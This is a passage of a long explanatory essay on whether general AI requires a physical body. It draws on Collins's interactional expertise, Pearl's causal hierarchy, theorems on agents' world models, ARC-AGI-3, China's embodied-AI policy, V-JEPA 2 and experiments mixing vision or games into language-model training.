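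The computer scientist Douglas Lenat's life's work was Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by having people type in millions of everyday facts, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Critics said nobody could acquire common sense this way, without a body. Lenat pointed to Madeleine, who seemed to have acquired hers from books and conversation.

Hubert Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body, with an inside and an outside, which other people could move around in the world. She also had physical sensations and emotions. Dreyfus thought this let her empathise with other people and share, to some extent, their practical way of dealing with things. He concluded that she could make sense of what they read to her in a way that a computer full of sentences could not.

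The sociologist Harry Collins thought this reply conceded too much. Dreyfus had built his case on bodily skills, and Madeleine had hardly any. If she could still understand the language of people who had them, then an individual needs only a minimal body to do so.

Collins himself held that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members. People who could not bend at the waist or the knees, for instance, would probably have no word for "chair". But one member with an unusual body can learn the language by spending enough time talking with the others, and she needs only enough of a body to take part in conversation. Collins called the resulting knowledge interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a practice without being able to do it.

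Collins tested the idea with imitation games based on Turing's. Colour-blind people answered written questions while pretending to have normal colour vision, and judges who did have it could not reliably pick them out. When people without perfect pitch pretended to have it, judges caught them easily. Both groups lacked the experience they were describing. Collins attributes the difference to conversation, because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colours, while few people ever hear much about what it is like to have perfect pitch.

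Collins did not take this as good news for language models, although they have processed more conversation than any person could. He has long argued that computers fail to understand language because they are not members of a society, and he does not regard exposure to text as membership. Someone who learns a language in a community tries out phrases, gets corrected and is gradually accepted as one of the group. Companies now train models on people's reactions to their answers, which is at least a limited version of this process. Whether or not it is enough, on Collins's view the obstacle is social and a robot body would not remove it.

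Sacks found that Madeleine's hands had normal sensation and suspected that she had never learned to use them because others had always done everything for her. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. One day, hungry and impatient, she reached out and took a bagel. Within about a year she was modelling heads in clay. She had learned about the world mostly through words, and learned to use her hands some sixty years later. Robots that run on language models learn in the same order, which Bakshi saw as a weakness. One case cannot prove much, but this unusual order did not permanently prevent Madeleine from learning to use her hands.

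### The brain they were born with

These cases show that a person can develop general intelligence without sight, the ability to walk, or skilled hands. We can't conclude from them that anyone could do so without all three and without touch, hunger and every other sensation as well. Madeleine came closest, but even she could hear and could feel the bagel, and no human has ever grown up with nothing but text.

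They also all had human brains. Efimov and colleagues stress that deaf-blind children inherit a disposition to learn language, which they think explains much of the success of these children's education. The brain of a child blind from birth evolved over hundreds of millions of years in animals that could see, so some of what sight teaches may already be built into it. This may be part of why the child can manage without vision. Studies of people cannot rule this out, because every participant descends from those animals.

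A neural network starts training with almost no such inheritance, so some AI researchers compare the first stage of an LLM's training to evolution rather than childhood. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called it a crude kind of evolution, which gives the model a starting point for later learning. By that comparison, LeCun's calculation leaves out most of the human side, because it omits everything that shaped the child's brain before she was born, which nobody knows how to express in bytes.

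## Can a system learn cause and effect without acting on the physical world?

In Held and Hein's experiment, the kitten that walked caused the changes it saw, while its partner in the basket only watched them. Computer scientists and statisticians have defined this difference mathematically. Their work shows that no amount of watching can answer some questions about cause and effect, which is the most rigorous support for the embodiment argument.

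### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

- Association is about what one observation tells you about another. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. P(y | x) is the probability of y in the cases where someone observes x.
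- Intervention is about what happens when someone changes something. If a shop doubles the price of toothpaste, how much will it sell? P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x by hand.
- Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise. If I took an aspirin and my headache stopped, would it have stopped anyway? P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

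Old sales records can't establish how customers would react to a price rise now, because they may not react as they did to earlier rises, when other conditions were different. Even a controlled experiment can't establish whether an aspirin helped a particular patient, because nobody can repeat the same afternoon without giving that patient the aspirin.

Pearl writes that passive observation alone cannot reveal the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data". Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They showed that for almost every system of causes, complete information at one level of the hierarchy (observation, intervention, counterfactuals) leaves some questions at the higher levels unanswered. A system chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception.

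### Two machines with the same table

Suppose a sealed machine has a light and a pump, and someone checks it at 100 random moments:

| | Pump on | Pump off |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 30 | 10 |
| Light off | 20 | 40 |

The pump runs 75% of the time when the light is on but only a third of the time when the light is off, so the two are clearly correlated. At least two kinds of wiring would explain this.

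In one, the light drives the pump. The light is on 40% of the time, and the pump runs 75% of the time when the light is on, so both are on 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of the time. In the other, the pump drives the light. The pump runs 50% of the time, and the light is on 60% of the time when the pump is running and 20% of the time when it is off. Both are therefore on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, and the other three numbers in the table also come out the same.

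Now someone opens the machine and switches the light on by hand. Whatever normally controls the light no longer affects it, so that part of the calculation is removed and the rest stays the same. The pump now runs 75% of the time if the light drives it, but still 50% of the time if the pump drives the light. A billion more observations of the sealed machine would only have made the four percentages in the table more precise.

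A third possibility is that a hidden timer controls both. Switching on the light would not separate this from the case where the pump drives the light, but switching on the pump would:

| Wiring | Pump runs after someone switches on the light | Light is on after someone switches on the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Light drives pump | 75% | 40% |
| Pump drives light | 50% | 60% |
| Hidden timer drives both | 50% | 40% |

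Observation can sometimes replace an experiment if the observer already knows something about the causes. Suppose sicker patients are more likely to take a drug and less likely to recover, and nothing else affects both. A researcher can then compare patients who are equally ill, and average the results according to how common each level of illness is:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, illness) × P(illness)

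The sum runs over the levels of illness. But the assumption that nothing else affects both is itself causal knowledge that doesn't come from the table. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's adage, "no causes-in, no causes-out".

### From intervening to having a body

This mathematics supports an argument for bodies. General intelligence requires predicting what actions will do. A system usually can't learn this from observation alone, so it must act on the world, which takes a body. Pearl's example of how people learn the effects of interventions is a child's "playful manipulation" of her surroundings.

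The argument begins soundly, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The symbol do(x) means that something sets x from outside, whether by hand or by other means. A program that deletes a line of code and runs the tests again has intervened on the code, just as the person who switched on the light intervened on the machine. Ma and Narayanan relied on this to argue that a system can learn about causes in a digital environment.

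A system can learn cause and effect from interventions that someone else carried out. Pearl lists randomised trials as a source of interventional knowledge, and a doctor who reads the report of a drug trial learns what the drug does without having treated any of the patients. Doctors learn most of what they know about drugs this way.

Pearl thought that machine learning in 2018 was stuck at the level of association because it only fitted patterns to data. He proposed giving machines explicit models of causes, and did not call for robots. A robot that only fitted patterns to its camera images would be stuck at the same level.

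### Learning from other people's experiments

A trial report can teach a reader about one drug, but it is less obvious that reading about experiments could teach a system to carry out new ones. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments and then discover something the textbook did not contain.

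One experiment used a small simulated world with five variables, A to E, and changed which ones affected which in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn and measured the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its results to choose the best intervention. A neural network learned to predict the expert's next action from records of these rounds, without taking any actions itself during training.

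In the training rounds, D never affected E, even through other variables. Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act in rounds where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented as the expert would have, found the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any round, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen anyone test.

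In a harder version that used pictures, the learner had to work out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward, and it could use a magic wand to change the objects' features. It learned much better when it also had to predict short explanations, for example that the object was correct because of its unique shape.

Explanations mattered even more for a language model. Lampinen and colleagues described the same task in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which only two of the three features were ever the right answer. Chinchilla could then identify the third feature when that was the right answer, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

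The result doesn't contradict Pearl's mathematics, because the records included the outcomes of interventions. Most text used to train language models probably contains many such outcomes too, in scientific papers and in programmers' accounts of how they fixed a bug. The learner also had to intervene in new systems itself, because observing them was not enough, but none of the interventions, in the records or by the learner, was physical.

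These worlds were tiny, with few possible experiments and no loops in which an effect feeds back into its cause. The researchers also chose the examples in the Chinchilla test because they worked well on the two familiar features. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that act during training to learn more robust strategies than those that only watch. Developers now train models by having them act in software tasks, which doesn't require a body either.

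### What a capable agent must have learned

Two mathematical results from Google DeepMind limit how well a system could perform by relying on good habits without causal knowledge.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to make good decisions after conditions change. Suppose someone switches on the light in the sealed machine by hand and offers the agent a ticket that costs 60p and pays £1 if the pump is running. The ticket is worth 75p if the light drives the pump but only 50p if the pump drives the light, so the agent should buy it only in the first case. To do so reliably, it has to distinguish the two kinds of wiring, and an observer can then infer from its choice which kind the machine has.

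The theorem makes this general. Let σ be a change that someone makes to the environment, U the reward, π_σ the agent's way of deciding after the change, and π*_σ the best possible way. The agent's regret is the amount of reward it loses by not deciding perfectly. Suppose its regret is never more than δ:

E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under π*_σ] − δ, for every σ in a large set of changes.

Then, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model includes every variable that affects the reward. If P(v | causes of v) is the true probability that a variable takes the value v given its direct causes, and P′ is the reconstructed probability, then

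|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ).

The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The proof works by mixing different changes until the best decision flips, and the mixture at that point reveals the probabilities. Conversely, an agent with a nearly correct causal model can use it to make nearly optimal decisions.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well without first experimenting on them, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The theorem assumes an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, which no real doctor could do. It also applies only to decisions that don't alter the environment, such as a diagnosis.

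The second result is about agents that do alter their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent good at a wide enough range of long tasks has learned a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use this term for many things, including programs that generate video. In the theorem it means an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.

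Suppose an agent can pursue any goal with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then determines an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to give the agent a choice between two ways of succeeding. For example, if a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice shows which is more likely to work. Enough such choices reveal the probabilities themselves.

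Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%. An agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of 11 steps could be wrong about that probability by up to 24 percentage points. If the goals have 101 steps, the limit falls to about 7 points. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate on goals of 1,001 steps must have a model accurate to within about 7 points. But an agent that only aims at the result of its next action doesn't need a model.

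This counts against the view Brooks defended in the 1990s that all intelligent behaviour can arise without internal models. His robots may have managed without elaborate models because they mostly responded to whatever was in front of them.

However, the theorem about long tasks requires less causal knowledge than the one about changed conditions. If two variables change together within a single time step, the same world model usually fits whichever one drives the other. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove this restriction.

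Neither theorem implies anything about bodies. Each assumes an agent that already does well and shows what information its behaviour must contain, but not how the agent got that information. The states could be the positions of a robot's joints or the files in a folder. In their experiment, Richens and colleagues used a random artificial environment with 20 states, and the agent learned from records of randomly chosen actions.

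Someone who thinks AGI needs a body can still use the theorems. An agent that could reliably carry out long physical tasks would need an accurate model of the physical world, and if it couldn't learn one from text, video and software, it would have to get one some other way. The theorems don't establish whether those sources are enough, which depends on the data they contain.

### Games without instructions

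ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn by acting in a purely digital world. ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a set of abstract, turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to try actions to see what they do, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles.

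The best AI model scored about 0.5% on the games when they came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. In both tests, the model could carry forward only its own written notes.

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game). This harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize published both scores at the same time, so the difference does not reflect progress over time. It uses the lower score to compare companies because all models are tested under the same conditions in that setup.

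The two scores together suggest that Astra's main difficulty in the standard test was keeping track of what it had already worked out. With the OpenAI features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting, including none. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it probably didn't succeed by trying everything.

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code, a tool the people in the trials did not have. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of how the patrols move. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This process can reasonably be described as experimental science.

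So a model without a physical body can discover unfamiliar causes by intervening, and with fewer interventions than most people need. But the games are much simpler than the world. They are deterministic, so an action always has the same effect in the same situation, and one try can establish a rule. Telling apart the three kinds of wiring in the sealed machine would take dozens of tries, because the light and the pump are only partly reliable. The games also have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's result makes it AGI.

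### Forming a hypothesis without a body

In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to find the rules of a game. Science also requires new explanations for things that nobody designed. Philosophers call the step from evidence to a new explanation abduction. Zahavy argues in the position paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't take this step without a model of the world based on physical experience.

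Michael Farmer's *Abduction Without a Body* (2026) replies to this argument. Farmer accepts that a body can help form knowledge in four ways. It corrects errors, because actions based on mistakes fail; it connects symbols to the things they stand for; it lets an agent learn causes by handling things; and it makes it easier for people with similar bodies to mean the same things by their words. He rejects only the premise that the agent doing the reasoning must be in continuous physical contact with the world while it forms a scientific hypothesis.

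His evidence is one session with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. He showed the model a diagram from a theory about the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave, and told it to search the web for similar images and use their sources to improve the theory. The model identified the diagram's drawing style as one common in maps of how galaxies' gravity bends light. The style uses short lines without arrowheads, because the quantity they represent looks the same after half a turn. The model then proposed that the two fields used the same mathematical structure, and its calculations supported this, apart from a constant factor.

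One real example would refute a claim that something can never happen, but this one is weak. Farmer supplied the idea of searching for similar pictures, the diagram contained equations, and he had already used the same model in the wider project. Nobody outside the project has confirmed the mathematics.

He therefore designed a better test, DAB-30, but had not run it when he published the paper. A system would receive 30 scientific diagrams without any explanation. Some would have a known match in another field, some would be decoys that look right but break an essential mathematical property, and some would have no known answer. The system would have to propose a match and check it, or decline to answer. A false match would lower its score more than a missed one.

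Few people would accept the premise that Farmer rejects, that a physicist must be touching something whenever she has an idea. The more common view is that she needed physical experience earlier in her life. Farmer answers that models can get the benefit of such experience from the diagrams and papers that people with bodies have produced. But he limits his claim to hypotheses that two mathematical structures are the same. He doesn't expect his method to produce causal hypotheses or design experiments, and allows that accounts based on bodies or interventions may be right about those.

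### What nobody has recorded

The best remaining argument for physical action is that some information has never been recorded. Suppose an engineer wants to know how hard someone must pull to free a bolt that has been rusting for ten years, or whether a new glue will hold damp oak through a winter. If nobody has measured these things, reading won't give a reliable answer. Video may show the bolt coming loose, but it doesn't directly record the force.

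An experiment in a simulator doesn't solve this problem. If a model drags a crate across a simulated floor, the force it needs depends on the friction the programmers chose. The model can learn how the simulator works by intervening in it, as Astra learned how a game works, but it learns about real floors only to the extent that the programmers modeled them accurately. Robot simulators often model contact between objects inaccurately, and that is where friction matters most.

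Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that when nobody can build a good model of an environment in advance, an agent has to do some of its learning in that environment, and can't learn faster than the environment responds. A computer can play a very large number of games overnight, but an agent testing a glue that takes a day to set has to wait a day to see the result.

This is a good reason to expect AI to need physical experiments, but a technician or a laboratory machine could carry them out and report the results. The case for a body is stronger when the information is too detailed or comes too quickly for anyone to report. A person tightening a screw into soft wood feels the resistance change and adjusts her grip before the thread strips. A model relying on a technician's descriptions would often adjust too late. It may need its own sensors and motors to learn that skill,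 but it could recommend the right screw from a table of test results.

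## Has research on embodied AI and world models produced more general AI?

Several large research programmes are based on the belief that learning from the physical world will make AI general sooner, or is the only way to make it general. China's government supports embodied AI partly for this reason. Elsewhere, some well-known researchers are building world models, which predict how an environment will change. If the belief is right, such training should improve a model's abilities broadly, including at tasks unrelated to robots. Researchers have begun to test this, though mostly on small models.

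### China's programme

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces how the idea entered Chinese policy. The Beijing city government's May 2023 measures to promote general AI listed embodied intelligence among the "new paths" to explore. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards published a guide that grades embodied systems on abilities such as perception, decision-making and generalisation, with AGI as the top grade, G5.

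In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the Government Work Report, China's annual statement of national priorities, for the first time. Later that month a national conference on embodied AI concluded that it was "an important technical path to achieve AGI". In October the Communist Party's Central Committee named embodied AI as one of a handful of technologies to develop faster.

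Leading Chinese scientists make similar but not identical claims. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the lack of physical interaction in large models "a bottleneck on the path to AGI". Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to AGI: models based on big data, embodied models, and emulation of the brain. He thinks integrating large models with the physical world can achieve AGI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has called embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence", which sounds stronger but doesn't mention AGI. Lu and Wang come closest to saying that AGI needs a body, though there may be a way around the bottleneck they describe.

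"Embodiment" also has a wider meaning in China than in most of the debate. A 2024 plan from Beijing's Haidian district defines it as the ability to interact in real time with physical *and virtual* environments. Hannas and colleagues count as embodied a "social simulator" in Wuhan, which the government hopes will help realise AGI. Someone could accept nearly everything in these documents and still think a simulated body would be enough.

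Many of the plans also start with a large model and add a robot. In 2023 the industry ministry called for a humanoid "brain" based on large AI models. The neuroscientist Pu Muming also says an LLM can serve as a robot's brain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence must develop from bodily experience, since the robot would get much of its general knowledge from a model trained without a body.

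AGI is also only one of the Chinese government's reasons for building robots, and probably not the main one. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in *Embodied AI*, a report for the German think tank MERICS, list economic growth, military power and "(possibly)" AGI as the benefits Chinese policymakers see. They argue that the Communist Party supports the technology because it sees AI as an economic input. China's workforce is shrinking, its labour costs are rising, and its electric-car industry already makes many of the parts robots need. The new five-year plan, which runs to 2030, lists embodied AI as a leading "new industry track".

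Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 fits this reading. Its targets are more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). The city could meet all of them without making any AI system more general.

Hannas and colleagues reply that China's leaders see no conflict between useful products and AGI, and expect each to help the other. They may be right, but if a labour shortage is enough to justify the spending, we can infer little from it about whether the government thinks AGI needs a body.

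China is also still pursuing LLMs. In April 2025 a single innovation centre in Shanghai hosted about 255 companies working on them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the world's leading developers of openly available language models. Xiaomi, one of the main companies behind Beijing's centre for embodied robots, also develops its own LLMs. China seems to be trying several approaches at once, much as Turing recommended.

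Hannas and colleagues list several advantages that embodied AI should have in theory. For example, a robot should be less prone to making things up, because the real world constrains it. They don't cite an experiment that shows this, and they accept that embodiment won't automatically lead to AGI. Their evidence consists of plans, institutes and publications, which show that China takes the idea seriously but not that it works.

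In the spring of 2026, Chang and colleagues found that Chinese companies still looked to research in the United States for breakthroughs in robots' "brains", and relied heavily on the American company Nvidia for chips and training software. They also warned that the robots in many dancing and kickboxing videos are pre-programmed or controlled by a person. Neither report describes a Chinese model that got better at mathematics, programming or any other desk work because of what it learned from a robot.

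### OpenAI drops robots and returns

In 2019, OpenAI's robotics team trained a neural network to control a robot hand as it solved a Rubik's Cube. The network trained entirely in simulation, where the team kept changing the cube's size, friction and other properties so that the real cube would be just another variation. The hand solved cubes with an average scramble about 60% of the time, and those with the hardest scrambles about 20% of the time. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the network learned only how to handle the cube.

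Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2021 that the company had disbanded its robotics team because robots produced too little data and it could make faster progress in fields with plentiful data. By 2025 the company was hiring for robotics again.

OpenAI's language models improved enormously while it had no robotics team, so a company evidently doesn't need one to make AI more capable. This doesn't show that robots would not have helped, because OpenAI also spent far more money and used far more computing power over the same period. But Google continued its robotics research throughout, and this gave its language models no obvious lead.

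### Predicting features instead of pixels

World models are a more direct attempt to give AI the physical knowledge that text may lack. LeCun argues for learning from video, partly because of his estimate of how much data reaches a child's eyes. He has worked for years on a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

A model can learn from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame, but most of those pixels are both unpredictable and unimportant. When a ball rolls across a lawn, the model can predict the ball's path but not how each blade of grass will move, and it still uses much of its capacity on the grass. A JEPA instead predicts a summary of the scene, which can include the ball and leave out the grass. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

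Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built the best-known example at Meta, with LeCun as a co-author. Training begins by cutting a video clip into small patches and hiding some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into vectors. A second network, the predictor, uses these to guess the vectors of the hidden patches. Training then reduces the error

| P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y) |

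where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the hidden patches. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly and supplies the right answers.

If the encoder gave every patch the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. The slow copy, Ē, makes this less likely because training updates it as a running average of E instead of adjusting it directly to reduce the error.

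V-JEPA 2 learned in this way from more than a million hours of internet video, along with a million still images. It received no information about actions beyond what the video showed. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated remotely by people. This predictor also received the arm's position and each change in it, so it could learn how the arm's movements affected the scene.

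To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. The model predicts the vector that each of many possible movements would lead to, and picks the movement whose predicted vector is closest to that of the goal picture. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats.

Assran and colleagues tested it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements from a collection of more than a million, and then from the same source of robot video as V-JEPA 2. Each figure is the average success rate in the two laboratories, with ten trials in each:

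| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These numbers are rough. The model did much better at moving a box to another place than at grasping alone, even though moving the box requires grasping it first. The set-ups differed, and chance can have a large effect in so few trials. People also did some of the planning. In the pick-up tasks, they gave the model three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

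In one of the laboratories, the team also tested Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, and the results favour LeCun's approach over predicting pixels. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-up task. However, because Cosmos was so slow, it could consider only a tenth as many movements as V-JEPA 2 at each step.

V-JEPA 2 is at least as good evidence for learning without a body as for embodied AI, which it is often taken to support. The model was trained on about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot video, yet it outperformed a model trained on far more robot movements. Once a system has learned from watching, a little experience of acting seems to help it a lot. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a system can learn a great deal about cause and effect from records of other agents'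 experiments.

V-JEPA 2 isn't more general than an LLM either. It recognises movements well and can often predict what a cook will do one second later, but it doesn't write or do mathematics. The researchers had to connect it to a language model to make it answer questions about videos.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop his approach. The company has raised about a billion dollars, but funding is not a research result, and V-JEPA 2 dates from his time at Meta. The claim that this approach will overtake LLMs in general intelligence remains a prediction.

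### Worlds that people and agents can explore

Other companies use "world model" for a system that produces a whole environment. World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, has released Marble, a program that makes three-dimensional worlds from text and images. Designers could use these worlds in games, and robotics companies could use them for training. Marble shows that a model can produce a convincing space, but not that doing so makes the model better at reasoning.

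Google DeepMind calls world models a stepping stone to AGI because agents could practise in an unlimited variety of simulated places. Its Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user can move through in real time. The world stays consistent for a few minutes.

This is an argument for virtual embodiment, and it holds only if the generated worlds behave enough like the real one and practice in them teaches something that carries over to other tasks. DeepMind has put its game-playing agent SIMA 2 into Genie's worlds, where it followed instructions in places it had never seen. But DeepMind built SIMA 2 on its language model, Gemini, so the agent already had most of its general knowledge before it entered those worlds. To support the stepping-stone idea, researchers would have to train an agent in Genie's worlds and find that it had become better at, say,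 law or programming.

### Robot data in a language model

A few experiments mix robot data into a language model. The classic example is *PaLM-E*, which Driess, Xia and colleagues built at Google (2023). They took PaLM, an LLM, and added networks that turn camera images and sensor readings into vectors the same size as PaLM's word vectors. An image could then appear in the middle of a sentence, just as a word would. The model wrote a plan in text, and separate programs moved the robot.

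In one test, mixed training more than doubled the model's success rate. The model had to plan how a robot should grasp and stack blocks after seeing only 320 examples of each task. It succeeded about 32% of the time when trained only on data from that robot, and about 74% of the time when also trained on data from other robots and a large collection of images and text from the web.

This is transfer *into* robotics. Data from the web and from other robots helped the robot plan, but that doesn't show whether robot experience improves anything else. The training lowered scores on tests of general language ability. The smallest model, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of PaLM's performance at generating text, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only 3.9%.

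The small model probably lost language ability because it trained on so little plain text, not because of the robot data. Plain text from Wikipedia made up about half a percent of the training mixture and robot data made up 8.9%, while nearly all the rest was images paired with text. The result shows that a large enough model can learn from robot data and keep most of its language ability, but Driess and colleagues did not find that robot data improved that ability.

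### Adding pictures and video

PaLM-E started from a language model that was already trained, which makes it hard to tell what each kind of data contributed. In 2026, several teams ran a cleaner test by training two models from scratch on the same text and giving only one of them visual data as well.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from Meta and New York University, with LeCun again a co-author. It compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of things. The team trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. They then measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts new text.

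The model trained on both text and video was slightly better than the text-only model at predicting ordinary web text, but slightly worse on a collection of notes that was less like the training data. Adding captioned images hurt text prediction more than adding video did, and the researchers suspect this is because captions differ from normal writing. A model trained on text, video, captioned images and recordings of movement through real spaces was slightly worse at text than the text-only model.

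Doubling the training data by adding visual data made almost no difference to language performance. The researchers present this as good news, because it means that a model can learn to process visual data without getting worse at language. But if text were only a shadow of reality, one might expect a model also trained on visual data to understand text better.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports an even less encouraging result, that training on real photographs and video made models slightly worse at predicting text. The models trained on text and learned to generate images at the same time, with a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens split equally between the two. Photographs raised perplexity by 0.075 and video by 0.052, while very simple images, such as plain backgrounds and noise, slightly improved text prediction. These effects are small, but they count against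 the view that the richness of the real world is what language models lack.

The best evidence that vision helps comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained models on up to 250 billion tokens of text, with up to 30 tokens of image data for every 100 of text. On average, the images made little difference to scores on 16 text benchmarks. But the models trained with images did better on questions about spatial layouts, even when the questions were entirely in words. The gain was larger in larger models.

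This is real transfer from seeing to reading, and it is in the ability where embodiment researchers would most expect it. It also has a price. Wu and colleagues estimated how much more computing a model with images needs in order to predict text as well as a text-only model. If r is the ratio of image tokens to text tokens, the total is

(1 + r) × Γ × the text-only amount

where Γ comes from their measurements. It is 0.952 when r is 0.1 and 0.899 when r is 0.3, so the extra cost is about 5% in the first case and 17% in the second. A developer who cares only about text would do better to spend that on more text, as long as there is more text to be had.

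*More Than Seeing* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing models trained with images to models that went through the same training with the visual content removed. The two groups had nearly the same average score across 15 text benchmarks, although the models trained with images scored higher in programming, general understanding and common sense. These gains must therefore have been small or offset by losses in other areas.

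Most of this training involved no robots, and none of the models controlled a body. Images alone seem to have supplied part of what text lacked, as in Xu and colleagues' study of word ratings.

### Games as training

Games are a cheap way to test whether acting in a simulated world, and not only watching, has wider benefits.

In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a model with seven billion parameters learned by trial and error to play simple arcade games such as Snake. It got better at Atari games it had never played and, more surprisingly, at mathematics questions with diagrams and questions from a range of academic subjects. Training on two games helped more than training on either one alone.

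However, *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that training models on Tetris and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, did not improve their performance on school mathematics problems or database programming. The models did get better at related games and at planning how to stack blocks. The paper concludes that spatial reasoning and search are not enough for the mathematics and programming tasks.

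The two results may both be right, because a question about a diagram has more in common with Snake than a word problem does. Improvements in small models after trial-and-error training can also be misleading. *Play to Generalize* used a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that another model in that family improved at mathematics even when they gave out rewards at random. The training seemed to bring out skills the model already had. A model that gets better at mathematics after playing Snake may therefore have learned little from the game.

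*STRATAGEM* (2026) reports substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming from training a model on games it plays against itself. Besides rewarding wins, the method gives extra weight to games in which the model reasoned in abstract terms that would also apply elsewhere, and it rewards reasoning that develops as the game goes on. Removing either of these additions made the results worse. If the benefit depends on selecting for abstract reasoning, the game is mostly a source of problems to think about, and other problems might work as well.

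A computer can generate endless new game positions and score them automatically, but it can do much the same with problems in mathematics and code. To show that acting in a simulated space has a further benefit, a study would have to find that an hour of training on games improves general reasoning more than an hour of training on mathematics. Even the most successful of these games don't involve a physical body.

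### Learning from a child's camera

The effect of vision may depend on how much text a learner has, so experiments with less text are a better guide to why seeing matters to children.

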